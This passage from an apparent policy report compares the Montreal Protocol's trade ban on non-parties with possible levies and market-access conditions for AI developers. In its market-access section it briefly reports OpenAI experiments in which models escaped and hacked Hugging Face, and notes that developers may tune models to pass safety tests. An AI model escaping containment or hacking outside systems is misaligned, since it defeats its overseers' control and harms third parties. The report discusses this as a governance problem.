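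A treaty can reduce this problem by not taking effect until enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol required at least eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret this threshold as a way to get countries past the tipping point together. They ran laboratory games in which players could make cooperation on trade depend on contributions to a shared good. Groups tried this link less often when it needed enough votes to pass the tipping point than when any one player could trigger it, but they coordinated successfully more often and did better overall. Governments face industry lobbies and elections that laboratory players do not, so the experiment is better evidence for the logic of the threshold than for its effect in 1987.

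The threat also has to be believable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that outsiders believed this one because the ban protected members from leakage. Suppose a member would lose 2 in business by barring trade with an outsider. If it kept trading, it would lose 3, because its manufacturers would lose sales to unrestricted rivals and more CFCs would reach the atmosphere. The member is better off imposing the ban. If it would lose only 1 by trading, it would keep trading, and outsiders could ignore the threat.

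Barrett adds that more severe punishments are usually less credible. A ban on all trade would have frightened outsiders more than a ban on CFCs and refrigerators, but it would also have cost members far more to carry out. Climate clubs that put tariffs on all of an outsider's goods have the same problem.

### Did the ban bring countries in?

South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the most important country said to have joined because of the ban. It needed members' markets. Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the trade rules threatened its access to the United States and Europe. It did not depend heavily on members for its CFCs. Its own plants supplied 36% of what it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and the OECD thought it could probably have become self-sufficient.

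The ban on importing CFCs from non-parties started in 1990, so Barrett's claim that members never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough is too strong. But the ban on exporting CFCs to non-parties only started in 1993, and members had until that year to ban the listed products. At the end of 1993 they gave up the idea of restricting electronics made with CFCs. Korea's largest exports at risk were therefore threatened by a clause that members later found they could not apply. The clause may still have influenced Korea, because in 1992 nobody could be sure how the experts would decide.

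Korea had other reasons to join. Members offered it help with new technology, and the multinational companies that made and used CFCs had signalled that they would abandon them. Korea also had a ten-year grace period, so it could join without cutting anything at first, and its consumption of CFCs and halons was 15% higher in 1994 than in 1986. The ban therefore only had to outweigh the burden of cuts that were some years away. Financial aid is a weaker explanation, because early estimates put Korea's costs well above what it could expect to receive.

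Money mattered more than the trade ban to India and China, which made clear that they would join only if rich countries helped pay for compliance. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of complying with the treaty. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, and donors added $80 million to cover the accession of India and China.

The timing suggests that the trade ban alone was not enough to bring developing countries in. The ban and the grace period had both been in the treaty since 1987, yet very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the 1990 agreement on the fund. Membership grew quickly after that agreement.

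The fund and the ban probably reinforced each other. In the simple version of the example, a payment of 4 would lower the cost of joining from 9 to 5, and three members would be enough to persuade the next state to join. India and China together had nearly 40% of the world's population, so once they joined, a country that stayed out had few large markets left. The OECD similarly concludes that the fund brought in India and China, and that the trade restrictions then made joining worthwhile for practically every other country.

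Neither the fund nor the ban explains why rich countries agreed to cut CFCs. The United States had banned them in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the protocol, and Canada, Sweden and Norway had taken similar steps. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* attributes much of the treaty's success to favourable circumstances, including a danger the public could easily understand, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. For some influential states, the benefits were large enough to justify acting alone. Barrett also cites the high number of deaths from skin cancer and the modest cost of substitutes as reasons why ozone was an easier problem than climate change.

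In 1987 American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year, and industry argued that no affordable alternatives existed. Switching turned out to cost far less than expected. Texas Instruments changed how it made electronics to reduce the need to clean circuit boards, and saved over $300,000 a year. The treaty helped lower costs by guaranteeing a market for whoever developed alternatives. DuPont, the largest American producer, had said in 1986 that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years if the incentives were right.

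The small number of producers helped too. A few companies in rich countries dominated the industry in 1987, and they were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. Only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first. *An International Climate Success Story*, from the Climate Leadership Council, an American group that campaigns for carbon pricing, says they included all the major producers. That leaves out China, which joined only in 1991 and was a very large producer by the mid-1990s.

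Statistical evidence on the ban's effect is scarce. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by the economist Ulrich Wagner, which found that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify and attributed this to the trade restriction. The tipping-point model predicts this effect, but it is hard to establish from ratification dates, because anything that affected many countries at once, such as the creation of the fund, would also make them ratify around the same time.

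The evidence on whether the ban prevented relocation is also ambiguous. The OECD found very few documented cases of companies moving CFC plants to escape the treaty. The ban removed much of the profit from moving, but cheap substitutes and near-universal membership would have had the same effect.

The ban probably mattered most for medium-sized exporting countries like Korea and, after 1990, for the many small countries that had little to gain from staying out. It probably did little to persuade the rich countries that started the treaty, and it was not enough to bring in India or China without funding.

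### Smuggling and secret production

A ban on trade with non-parties does not address cheating by members or by companies inside them. By the mid-1990s smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, equal to about half the EU's total consumption of CFCs and halons in 1994. *The Economist* reported that CFCs were for a time second only to cocaine in street value in Miami.

The different deadlines for rich and poor countries made CFC smuggling possible. Owners of old air conditioners in rich countries still needed CFCs to service them, and factories in developing countries could still make CFCs legally. Rich countries could also produce a limited amount for export to developing ones. Recycled CFCs were exempt from the limits, so smugglers could label new gas as recycled. They could also declare that a cargo was only passing through a port and then sell it there. Operation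 Cool Breeze, a task force of American customs, tax and environmental officials, uncovered many of the illegal shipments to Florida.

In 1997 members agreed to require a licence for every import and export of controlled substances, so that officials could compare the importing and exporting countries' records. They also adopted UNEP's *Article 4A*, which bars a member still producing a chemical after its phase-out deadline from exporting used or recycled supplies of it. The rule was a response to countries such as Russia, which had missed its deadline and could have passed off new CFCs as recycled. Members rejected a proposal to ban trade with any member that failed to set up licensing. They were evidently more reluctant to use trade penalties against each other than against outsiders.

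Developing-country members had to stop producing CFCs for nearly all uses by 2010. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that someone was probably still making them. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, a gas used to make insulating foam, was falling more slowly than expected. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production.

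A second team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, found much of the source in 2019. Monitoring stations on South Korea's Jeju Island and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded a jump in CFC-11 whenever polluted air reached them. The team ran weather models backwards to trace where that air had come from, and estimated that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

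China had been a member since 1991, so Article 4 did not apply. The treaty's procedure for members that break its limits relies mainly on asking for explanations and offering help. Members can also issue cautions, and a lawyer who helped design the procedure, quoted by the OECD, said they could arguably suspend a country's rights. In this case, publicity and Chinese enforcement seem to have been enough. Later measurements showed that emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level by 2019. That November, members adopted a decision urging each other to prevent illegal production and to report the causes of significant cases.

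The air samples mattered because the treaty otherwise relies on governments' own reports. Those reports have often been late. By August 1997, 38 countries had still not submitted their data for 1995. The reports also omit illegal factories, but air samples can detect the gas those factories release.

### The new ban on trade in HFCs

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase HFCs down. The amendment also extends Article 4 to HFCs, so from 2033 members will have to ban HFC trade with any state that has not accepted the new limits.

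Every state had joined the protocol by 2009 and accepted its first four amendments by 2014, so the trade ban no longer applied to anyone. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* explains that the Kigali Amendment has made the ban relevant again. By January 2026, 172 countries had ratified the amendment. The ban under Kigali is still years away, so they cannot have been reacting to lost trade, though some may have ratified in anticipation of it. Money from the Multilateral Fund and the wish to slow climate change are also plausible reasons, and nobody has yet separated the effects of these motives.

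### When a ban on non-parties can work

The ban put pressure on non-members because members were the main suppliers of CFCs and the main customers for refrigerators and electronics. Korea could have made its own CFCs, but it could not have replaced the American and European markets. If India, China and other large countries had stayed out together, they could have traded these goods with each other. Each member's ban would then have hurt them less, and a treaty among rich countries might never have reached the tipping point.

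Members also had to want to carry out the ban. Their own manufacturers faced competition from countries without limits, so the ban protected those companies as well as the ozone layer. Members might have stopped supporting the ban if it had cut them off from something they could not easily replace, but they had already decided to stop using CFCs.

Customs officers had to recognise goods to enforce restrictions on them. They could identify a refrigerator or a cylinder of CFCs, although smugglers sometimes deceived them with false labels, but they could not tell whether a circuit board had been cleaned with CFCs. The threat to restrict such products may have worked while it was unclear whether this was feasible, but a country deciding whether to join after 1993 had much less reason to worry about it.

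Finally, outsiders needed an affordable way to comply. Substitutes, the grace period and the Multilateral Fund lowered the cost of joining, and Article 4's exemption let a state keep its trade without signing the treaty. Without these, some poor countries might have accepted the loss of trade, or joined and then failed to make the cuts.

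## Could a country charge a levy on AI built to lower safety standards?

A levy would be milder than the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, because a foreign developer could pay it and keep selling. The obvious precedent is the EU's carbon charge, which is based on tonnes of carbon dioxide. A levy on AI needs a different quantity to charge for, one that the regulating country can measure for a model trained abroad, that the developer would find hard to misreport, and that rises with the danger the model poses.

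The main candidates for the levy's base are the computing power used in training, the amount sold, the model's safety test results, and the money its developer saved by skipping safety work.

### Training compute

Among the possible bases for a levy, computing power (compute) is the most like carbon. Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes a permit market for it. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute that developers may use for them. Developers would need tradable permits for their share. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier, so a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme.

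Suppose a run takes 100 units of compute and permits cost $1 million per unit. A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 pays $80 million, and one with a multiplier of 1.5 pays $150 million. The second developer would save money by improving its safeguards enough to get the 0.8 multiplier, as long as the improvements cost less than $70 million.

Trading would also produce a price that a border charge could use, as the EU's charge uses the price of carbon allowances. But the permit cost of a model's single training run would have to be spread across all its customers, whereas each tonne of steel has its own emissions. If a domestic developer paid $150 million for permits and sold 100 million subscriptions, the matching charge on a foreign rival would be $1.50 per subscription. Officials would have to set that charge before they knew how many subscriptions either company would sell.

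Christoph considers compute easier to verify than a model's capabilities, because cloud companies already track their customers' hourly chip use. For a model trained abroad, though, the regulating country would depend on a foreign cloud company's records, and a developer with its own data centres would be reporting on itself. Monitoring mechanisms built into the chips might help eventually, but engineers have hardly examined the ones that policy proposals rely on, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Officials could follow the EU's practice of using default values and assume that a developer without verified records used as much compute as the largest known run. Developers might also split a run into pieces that each fall below the threshold, as Christoph acknowledges.

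Even an accurate compute figure would be a poor guide to danger. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", and without the multiplier a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same for training runs that used equal compute. Regulators have also had trouble choosing which compute to count. Early rules counted compute from pre-training, when a model learns from a vast body of text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives this as an example of a measure going wrong, because later training by trial and reward, and the compute a model uses while answering, have since become more important. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, adds that some risks are unrelated to the model's properties and depend instead on, for example, how a developer guards its algorithmic secrets or whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems.

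### Tokens and revenue

Sales are easier to tax because the customers are in the regulating country. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. If a customer's bill is $1 and the tax is 10%, the provider owes 10 cents to the government of the customer's country, wherever the data centre is. The tax therefore covers foreign providers without a separate border charge, much as value-added tax does. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that governments outside the United States already tax digital services this way and collect the money through the seller.

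Counting tokens is not straightforward. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the US Congressional Budget Office, complains in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) that it is hard to work out what one token is. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on the software that splits it up. A provider could lower its reported count by splitting the text differently or by leaving out the tokens that a model generates while reasoning, which the customer never sees.

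Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the provider's figures against their own logs. If that failed, the provider would pay according to average use for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings. They admit that only auditor access would work today, and developers are likely to resist it most. A tax on revenue would avoid much of this trouble, because customers' payments leave records in the regulating country.

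But neither tokens nor revenue shows how dangerous a model is. Under a levy on revenue, a careful developer with sales of $1 billion would owe 100 times as much as a reckless one with sales of $10 million. This matters little for Irwin and colleagues, who want to replace the tax revenue that governments lose when AI displaces workers. But the rate of a safety levy would have to depend on how dangerous each model is, so officials would need to evaluate the models anyway.

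### Evaluation results

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) contains a formula for a tax of this kind:

> tax = revenue × misalignment

Misalignment here is a score from 0 to 1 for how far an AI system departs from what humanity wants, and the levy is the developer's revenue multiplied by that score. A developer with revenue of $200 million and a score of 0.1 would owe $20 million, and one with a score of 1 would owe all its revenue. No accepted test produces such a score.

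The regulating country could at least test a foreign model without the developer's help by buying access. But its testers would see only the version on sale, not the developer's internal models or its defences against theft. The developer could also prepare the model for the tests. Faivre and Cen consider tax exemptions for models that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that firms may pass while doing little to reduce the underlying risk.

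Test results still come closer to measuring danger than compute or sales do, but they are hard to convert into a levy amount. One model might be good at cyberattacks and another at biology, and there is no standard way to weigh one against the other. If testers found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the government would want to keep the model out rather than admit it for a higher fee, which calls for a market-access condition instead of a levy.

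### Avoided safety spending

A country could instead charge foreign developers what they save by not following its rules. This fits the usual purpose of a border adjustment, which C2ES's *Border Carbon Adjustments* (2026) describes as making domestic and foreign producers face the same costs.

Developers would report their own safety spending, and it would be easy to misreport. The same engineers may train a model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones, so a company could book much of its ordinary product work as safety spending. An auditor could confirm that the company paid their salaries, but could not easily tell what share of their work was for safety. Officials could instead charge a standard amount based on what domestic developers spend, but they would then have to decide how much credit to give for safety rules abroad. The EU avoided that decision in its carbon border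 levy by giving credit only for carbon prices.

Money spent is also a poor measure of safety. A developer that found a cheaper safeguard would owe more than one that spent heavily on useless tests. Some costs of safety rules also never appear as spending, such as sales lost while a developer waits for approval.

### Do current proposals include a border adjustment?

Christoph suggests that coalitions of countries recognise each other's audits so that developers need not repeat them, but he does not propose a levy or say how members should treat models from outside the coalition. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap the compute used to run models for consumers, but would exempt training to avoid damaging research. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan by Larsen and colleagues, in which countries jointly cap their production of computing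 hardware and robots and auction tradable permits to build them. A common cap would limit leakage between those countries, but not to countries that stayed out.

Leakage is more prominent in the debate about taxes. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that a compute tax would send investment abroad and do little to slow AI worldwide. A border charge would answer only part of this objection, because it would not apply to what relocated developers sold in third countries.

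Faivre and Cen also expect mobile firms to shift training, data centres or reported profits to places with lower taxes. They suggest that governments coordinate their taxes, or tax the consumption of AI services, which is harder to relocate. Neither remedy is a border adjustment, although a consumption tax would apply to imports. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would similarly tax final AI services rather than productive investment. That makes sense for raising revenue, but it largely leaves out training, where much of the danger begins.

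The nearest thing to a border adjustment on compute is in an American plan to tax data centres. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee from 2027, has drafted a tax on data centres' gross receipts. Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) reports that his earlier white paper also proposed a withholding tax on American customers' payments to a data centre in space if its owner tried to avoid the data-centre tax by labelling it a non-American asset.

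A similar tax on payments to ground-based foreign data centres would work much like a border adjustment if it credited taxes paid abroad. It would not apply to a foreign developer that ran its model in its own data centre and sold Americans only a subscription, unless the tax also covered part of the subscription price.

In November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad, though he gave no details (AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). Such a tax would discourage American companies from relocating but would cost foreign developers nothing.

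### The danger does not grow with each sale

The harm from carbon dioxide grows with each tonne, so if the EU's charge leads a mill to make one less tonne of steel, that tonne's emissions are avoided. But much of the risk from a dangerous AI model comes from building it. Thieves could steal the model, or its developer could lose control of it during testing, before it had any customers, so having one fewer customer would make almost no difference to either risk.

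*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) addresses this problem in a formula for the harm a misaligned model could do. The formula multiplies the model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and its reach (the share of users and other systems it could affect). A powerful model kept inside a laboratory would have a reach close to zero and so would appear almost harmless, so the formula sets a minimum reach for the most capable models. Faivre and Cen likewise recommend taxing production or inputs when the harm lies in training a large model rather than in how many people use it.

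Suppose a foreign model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. Its developer sells 100 million subscriptions worldwide, 1 million of them in the regulating country. Dividing the expected harm equally among all subscriptions gives a charge of $100 each. If nobody cancels, the country collects $100 million, or 1% of the expected harm.

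Suppose the developer could remove the danger by spending $500 million on safety. This would be worth it for the world, but it would save the developer only the $100 million levy, so the developer would do better to pay the levy and leave the model as it is. It could also leave the market, so the levy can never cost it more than the profit it makes there. To recover the whole $10 billion from its own market, the country would have to charge $10,000 per subscription. Almost nobody would pay that, so the levy would amount to a ban.

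A small market weakens the carbon charge less than it weakens an AI levy. A steelmaker that sends 1% of its output to the EU faces the full carbon price on that 1%, and can save money by cutting those emissions alone. But an AI developer usually has to make one decision about the safety of its training run for all its customers. The developer in the example would face the full $10 billion only if every country where it sold subscriptions charged $100 per subscription.

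Part of the risk does grow with sales. A larger customer base will include more criminals, and customers' payments help fund the next model. If $2 billion of the expected harm rose in proportion to subscriptions, a charge of $20 per subscription would equal the expected harm each one adds.

The $10 billion is a guess. Faivre and Cen describe estimates of catastrophic risk as inherently speculative. The charge in the example would be $10 instead of $100 if the chance of catastrophe were one in ten thousand, and $1,000 if it were one in a hundred. An official would have little basis for choosing among these figures.

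### Protecting domestic firms

A levy makes more sense as a way to stop domestic firms from losing customers because of their own country's tax or safety rule. To set such a levy, officials need to know only what the domestic policy costs, not how dangerous each model is.

Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10% tax on data centres' gross revenue, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). If an American AI provider spends half its revenue on renting data centres, and their owners pass on the whole tax, its costs would rise by 5 cents per dollar of sales. A 5% levy on a similar foreign provider's American sales would cancel that provider's advantage. If the foreign provider's own government already taxed data centres at 2%, adding 1 cent per dollar of sales to its costs, the levy would fall to 4%. The American government could add a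 standard amount to the levy for the cost of safety tests, though this would be a rougher estimate.

The levy should not exceed the domestic cost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade Tools for Climate Action* notes that most American proposals for carbon charges on imports are not true border adjustments, because they have no domestic carbon price to match. A charge on foreign compute at twice the domestic rate, which the personal website djarid proposes for Britain, would also be a tariff meant to attract data centres. Some trade agreements limit customs duties on electronic transmissions, so how a country collects the levy could matter as well as the rate.

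Protecting domestic firms can reduce risk indirectly. Developers that keep their domestic customers have less reason to relocate or to lobby against the safety rule, so the rule is more likely to survive. But a foreign developer that pays the 5% levy can go on training its models as before. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may treat a tax as a cost of doing business and see no reason to change. The government could spend the money on testing models or preparing for accidents, but paying the levy would not make the foreign model safer.

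## How would access to a market be made conditional on foreign safety standards?

Under a market-access condition, a developer cannot sell in the market unless it meets the safety standard, whereas a levy would let it pay instead. The government imposing the condition must decide whether to judge the model on sale, the developer's conduct everywhere it operates, or the rules of the country it operates in.

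Suppose a foreign developer has three models. It sells one in the regulating country and another only at home, and it keeps its most capable model in-house. If officials test the model sold in their country, their tests do not cover the other two. A condition on the developer's conduct covers all three. A condition on its home country also covers the models of every other developer there, including those that sell nothing abroad.

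| What officials judge | Proof required | Who provides and checks it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model on sale | The version that customers use passes safety tests | The developer gives access, and the regulating country's testers run the tests | Internal models, accidents during development, weak defences against theft |
| The developer's conduct | The developer follows safety procedures on all its large training runs | The developer supplies records, and auditors check them on site | Other developers in the same country, and anything hidden from the auditors |
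| The home country | The country has adequate rules and enforces them | The home government supplies evidence, and a foreign regulator or international body audits it | Careless firms that a good regulator overlooks |

A rule about developers' conduct would cover experiments like OpenAI's, in which models escaped and hacked Hugging Face. Tests on the version that customers use would not have shown how well OpenAI contained those models. A conduct rule is a process-based condition, like the abandoned restriction on electronics made with CFCs, so the evidence is in the developer's records, not in the product. Inspectors would need to see those records and visit the laboratory, and the developer's government may not allow this.

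Making access depend on the safety rules of a developer's home country deals most directly with leakage, since a developer that moved to a country with weak rules would lose its customers in the strict one. But it would treat a careful developer no better than a careless one in the same country. For a developer like Alibaba, which trains models outside China, officials would also have to judge at least two countries' rules.

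### Certifying whole countries

Under jurisdictional certification, officials approve a country's whole regulatory system instead of individual firms or products. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest plan for applying this to AI. An International AI Organization would develop minimum standards and certify the countries that meet them. Participating states would admit only AI products whose supply chains lie entirely in certified countries.

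A hospital in one of these states could not buy software for summarising patients' notes if a contractor in an uncertified country had adapted the underlying model for medical use. This would hold even if a company in a certified country had trained the model, and however well the software performed in tests. The plan also covers goods developed with the help of uncertified AI. If a foreign carmaker used an uncertified model to design its brakes, the ban would apply to the car, though customs officers could not detect the model's use by inspecting the brakes.

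To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it can enforce them. Trager and colleagues compare this with how the Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body, checks whether a country's controls achieve 11 defined outcomes. Outcomes are harder to judge for AI, because a country that has had no AI catastrophe may have a good regulator or may just have been lucky, whereas inspectors of money-laundering controls can count prosecutions and seized assets.

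National regulators would still examine the developers. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to protect secrets, because international inspectors who saw how a leading laboratory trains its models might pass that knowledge to its rivals. But other countries would then have to trust a regulator whose evidence they cannot see.

Many countries would have trouble qualifying. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. The certification plan lets the new organization monitor firms for any country that asks, while the country itself imposes the penalties. Aviation offers a model for this kind of help. After the United Nations agency for aviation standards, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audited Kyrgyzstan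 in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to train its officials.

A ban on imports puts no pressure on a developer that sells only at home, but that developer may still need foreign chips. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that participating states could also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. Certification would not guarantee access to chips, because a government could keep refusing them to a certified rival for other reasons.

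The remaining problem is getting participating states to apply these bans. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes a basic version, in which each state chooses whether to restrict trade, and a strong version, in which a state must put the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Suppose a state gains 3 by continuing to buy cheap AI from an uncertified country. In the basic version, it keeps the 3 and hopes that others will enforce the ban. In the strong version, it would lose its certificate and, with it, say, 10 from AI exports to other certified states.

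This works only if the other states are willing to withdraw the certificate. They might not dare to if the offender were the United States or China, whose AI their own companies use. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade that reduced the strong version to the basic one or ended the arrangement.

The plan also excludes AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, so a government could put its riskiest project under the defence ministry and keep its certificate.

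### Which models would need a licence?

In 2023, Trager and colleagues outlined an initial set of standards under which a certified country would license frontier models, the firms that train them, and large data centres. They suggested, for example, licensing any model trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

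An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip at the time, carries out about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A thousand of them would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an unlicensed data centre could not quickly train a model that needed a licence.

Enacted laws set higher compute thresholds than the 2023 suggestion. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set the threshold at 10²⁶. The 2023 suggestion's threshold was therefore ten times lower than the EU's and a hundred times lower than the two states'. The suggestion was also stricter because none of the three laws requires developers to get a regulator's approval before training or releasing a model.

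Differences in compute thresholds would complicate certification. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is subject to extra duties under EU law but falls below California's threshold. If the EU certified a country with California's rules, it would admit that model without anyone having checked it against the European standard.

### Airlines, drug factories and personal data

The US Federal Aviation Administration has rated foreign aviation authorities, rather than individual airlines, since 1992. It checks whether each authority has the laws, inspectors and licensing system to hold its country's airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. If an authority fails, its country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States, but they can usually keep their existing flights under closer inspection.

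Several governments have made changes to recover their rating. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014, after finding among other things that it had too few inspectors. The Indian government approved the hiring of 75 more, and the FAA restored the rating 14 months after the downgrade. Mexico took over two years, from May 2021 to September 2023, during which even its best-run airlines could not add American routes. Thailand took more than nine years. Thai Airways had dropped its last American route shortly before the 2015 downgrade, which may help explain why the government acted with less urgency.

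A foreign regulator can have a good rating and still supervise poorly. For years, most countries accepted the FAA's approval of Boeing aircraft with little checking of their own. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. After the second crash, other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests could similarly mislead countries that trusted it.

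The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects individual foreign plants that make medicines for the American market, because tests on a few tablets can miss contamination in the rest of a batch. The FDA cannot make a plant in India or China admit its inspectors. But since 2012 American law has treated drugs from a plant that delays or refuses an inspection as adulterated, so officials can stop them at the border. A similar rule for AI would give inspectors leverage over a foreign laboratory even if they had no legal power to enter it.

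The FDA has struggled to inspect enough foreign drug plants. In 2007 congressional auditors estimated that the agency would need more than 13 years to inspect each one once. A few months later American patients began to die after taking heparin, a blood thinner, made with a contaminated ingredient from a Chinese plant that the FDA had never inspected. In 2016 the auditors counted almost 1,000 foreign plants, about a third of the total, that the FDA might never have visited. The FDA also used to give many foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice of an inspection, which left them time to hide problems.

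There are far fewer frontier AI developers than drug factories. An AI regulator could visit every developer each year if it had enough experts and the developers' governments agreed.

Closing a supplier can also hurt the people the regulator is trying to protect. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found shredded quality records at an Indian plant that made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a common cancer drug. The company stopped production, hospitals ran short, and the FDA allowed imports of a Chinese version it had not approved. For the same reason, a regulator might be reluctant to remove an AI model that hospitals and banks relied on.

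Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to another country if the European Commission has decided that the country protects such data adequately. The EU's highest court has interpreted "adequate" protection as "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU. This rule covers data leaving the EU rather than services entering it, but a market-access condition that tested a country's AI safety rules would require a similar judgement about foreign law. In over 25 years, the Commission has approved fewer than 20 countries and territories.

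The prospect of approval has led some countries to change their rules. South Korea strengthened the independence of its data regulator in 2020 and won approval the next year. Japan adopted extra protections before its approval in 2019, but they apply only to data from Europe. AI certification could have equally narrow results if a government tightened its rules only for models meant for export.

Decisions on the United States have been the least stable. The EU's court struck down one arrangement in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, mainly because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. The more than 5,000 companies that had signed up to the second arrangement could not change American surveillance law themselves.

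Many companies went on transferring data under standard contracts, which EU law allows as an alternative to approval of the whole country. This was still risky, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion over transfers made under such contracts. An AI law could similarly let careful developers in uncertified countries qualify for market access through inspections. If officials certify only countries, as Trager and colleagues propose, those developers would have to wait for their governments to act.

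### What the EU can already do

Under the AI Act, a foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose AI model on the market there, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, have outside experts test the models, and report serious incidents. The Act binds foreign developers only if they sell in the EU, but some of these duties concern their work in laboratories abroad.

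The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, using independent experts and, if necessary, access to source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

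The European Commission's power to remove a model is indirect. *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the provider must comply or face a fine. The Commission can also accept a provider's promise to reduce a systemic risk, make the promise legally binding, and close the case.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests, asking some leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 other companies received questions about copyright and training data. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had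 learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

Officials and lawmakers disagree about how far the Act covers development. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Four members of the European Parliament say this leaves Europeans unprotected. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even if the courts accept this reading, the Commission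 could act only after an escape, so developers would face no penalty for careless tests that caused no accident.

The AI Office also relies heavily on what developers choose to disclose. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The office has about 125 staff for all its work.

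A foreign government can also obstruct safety testing. The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its skill at cyberattacks, after American export-control orders. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. A willing developer may therefore not be free to cooperate, and the regulator must then decide whether to punish it for its government's decision.

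### The American ban on Chinese and Russian car software

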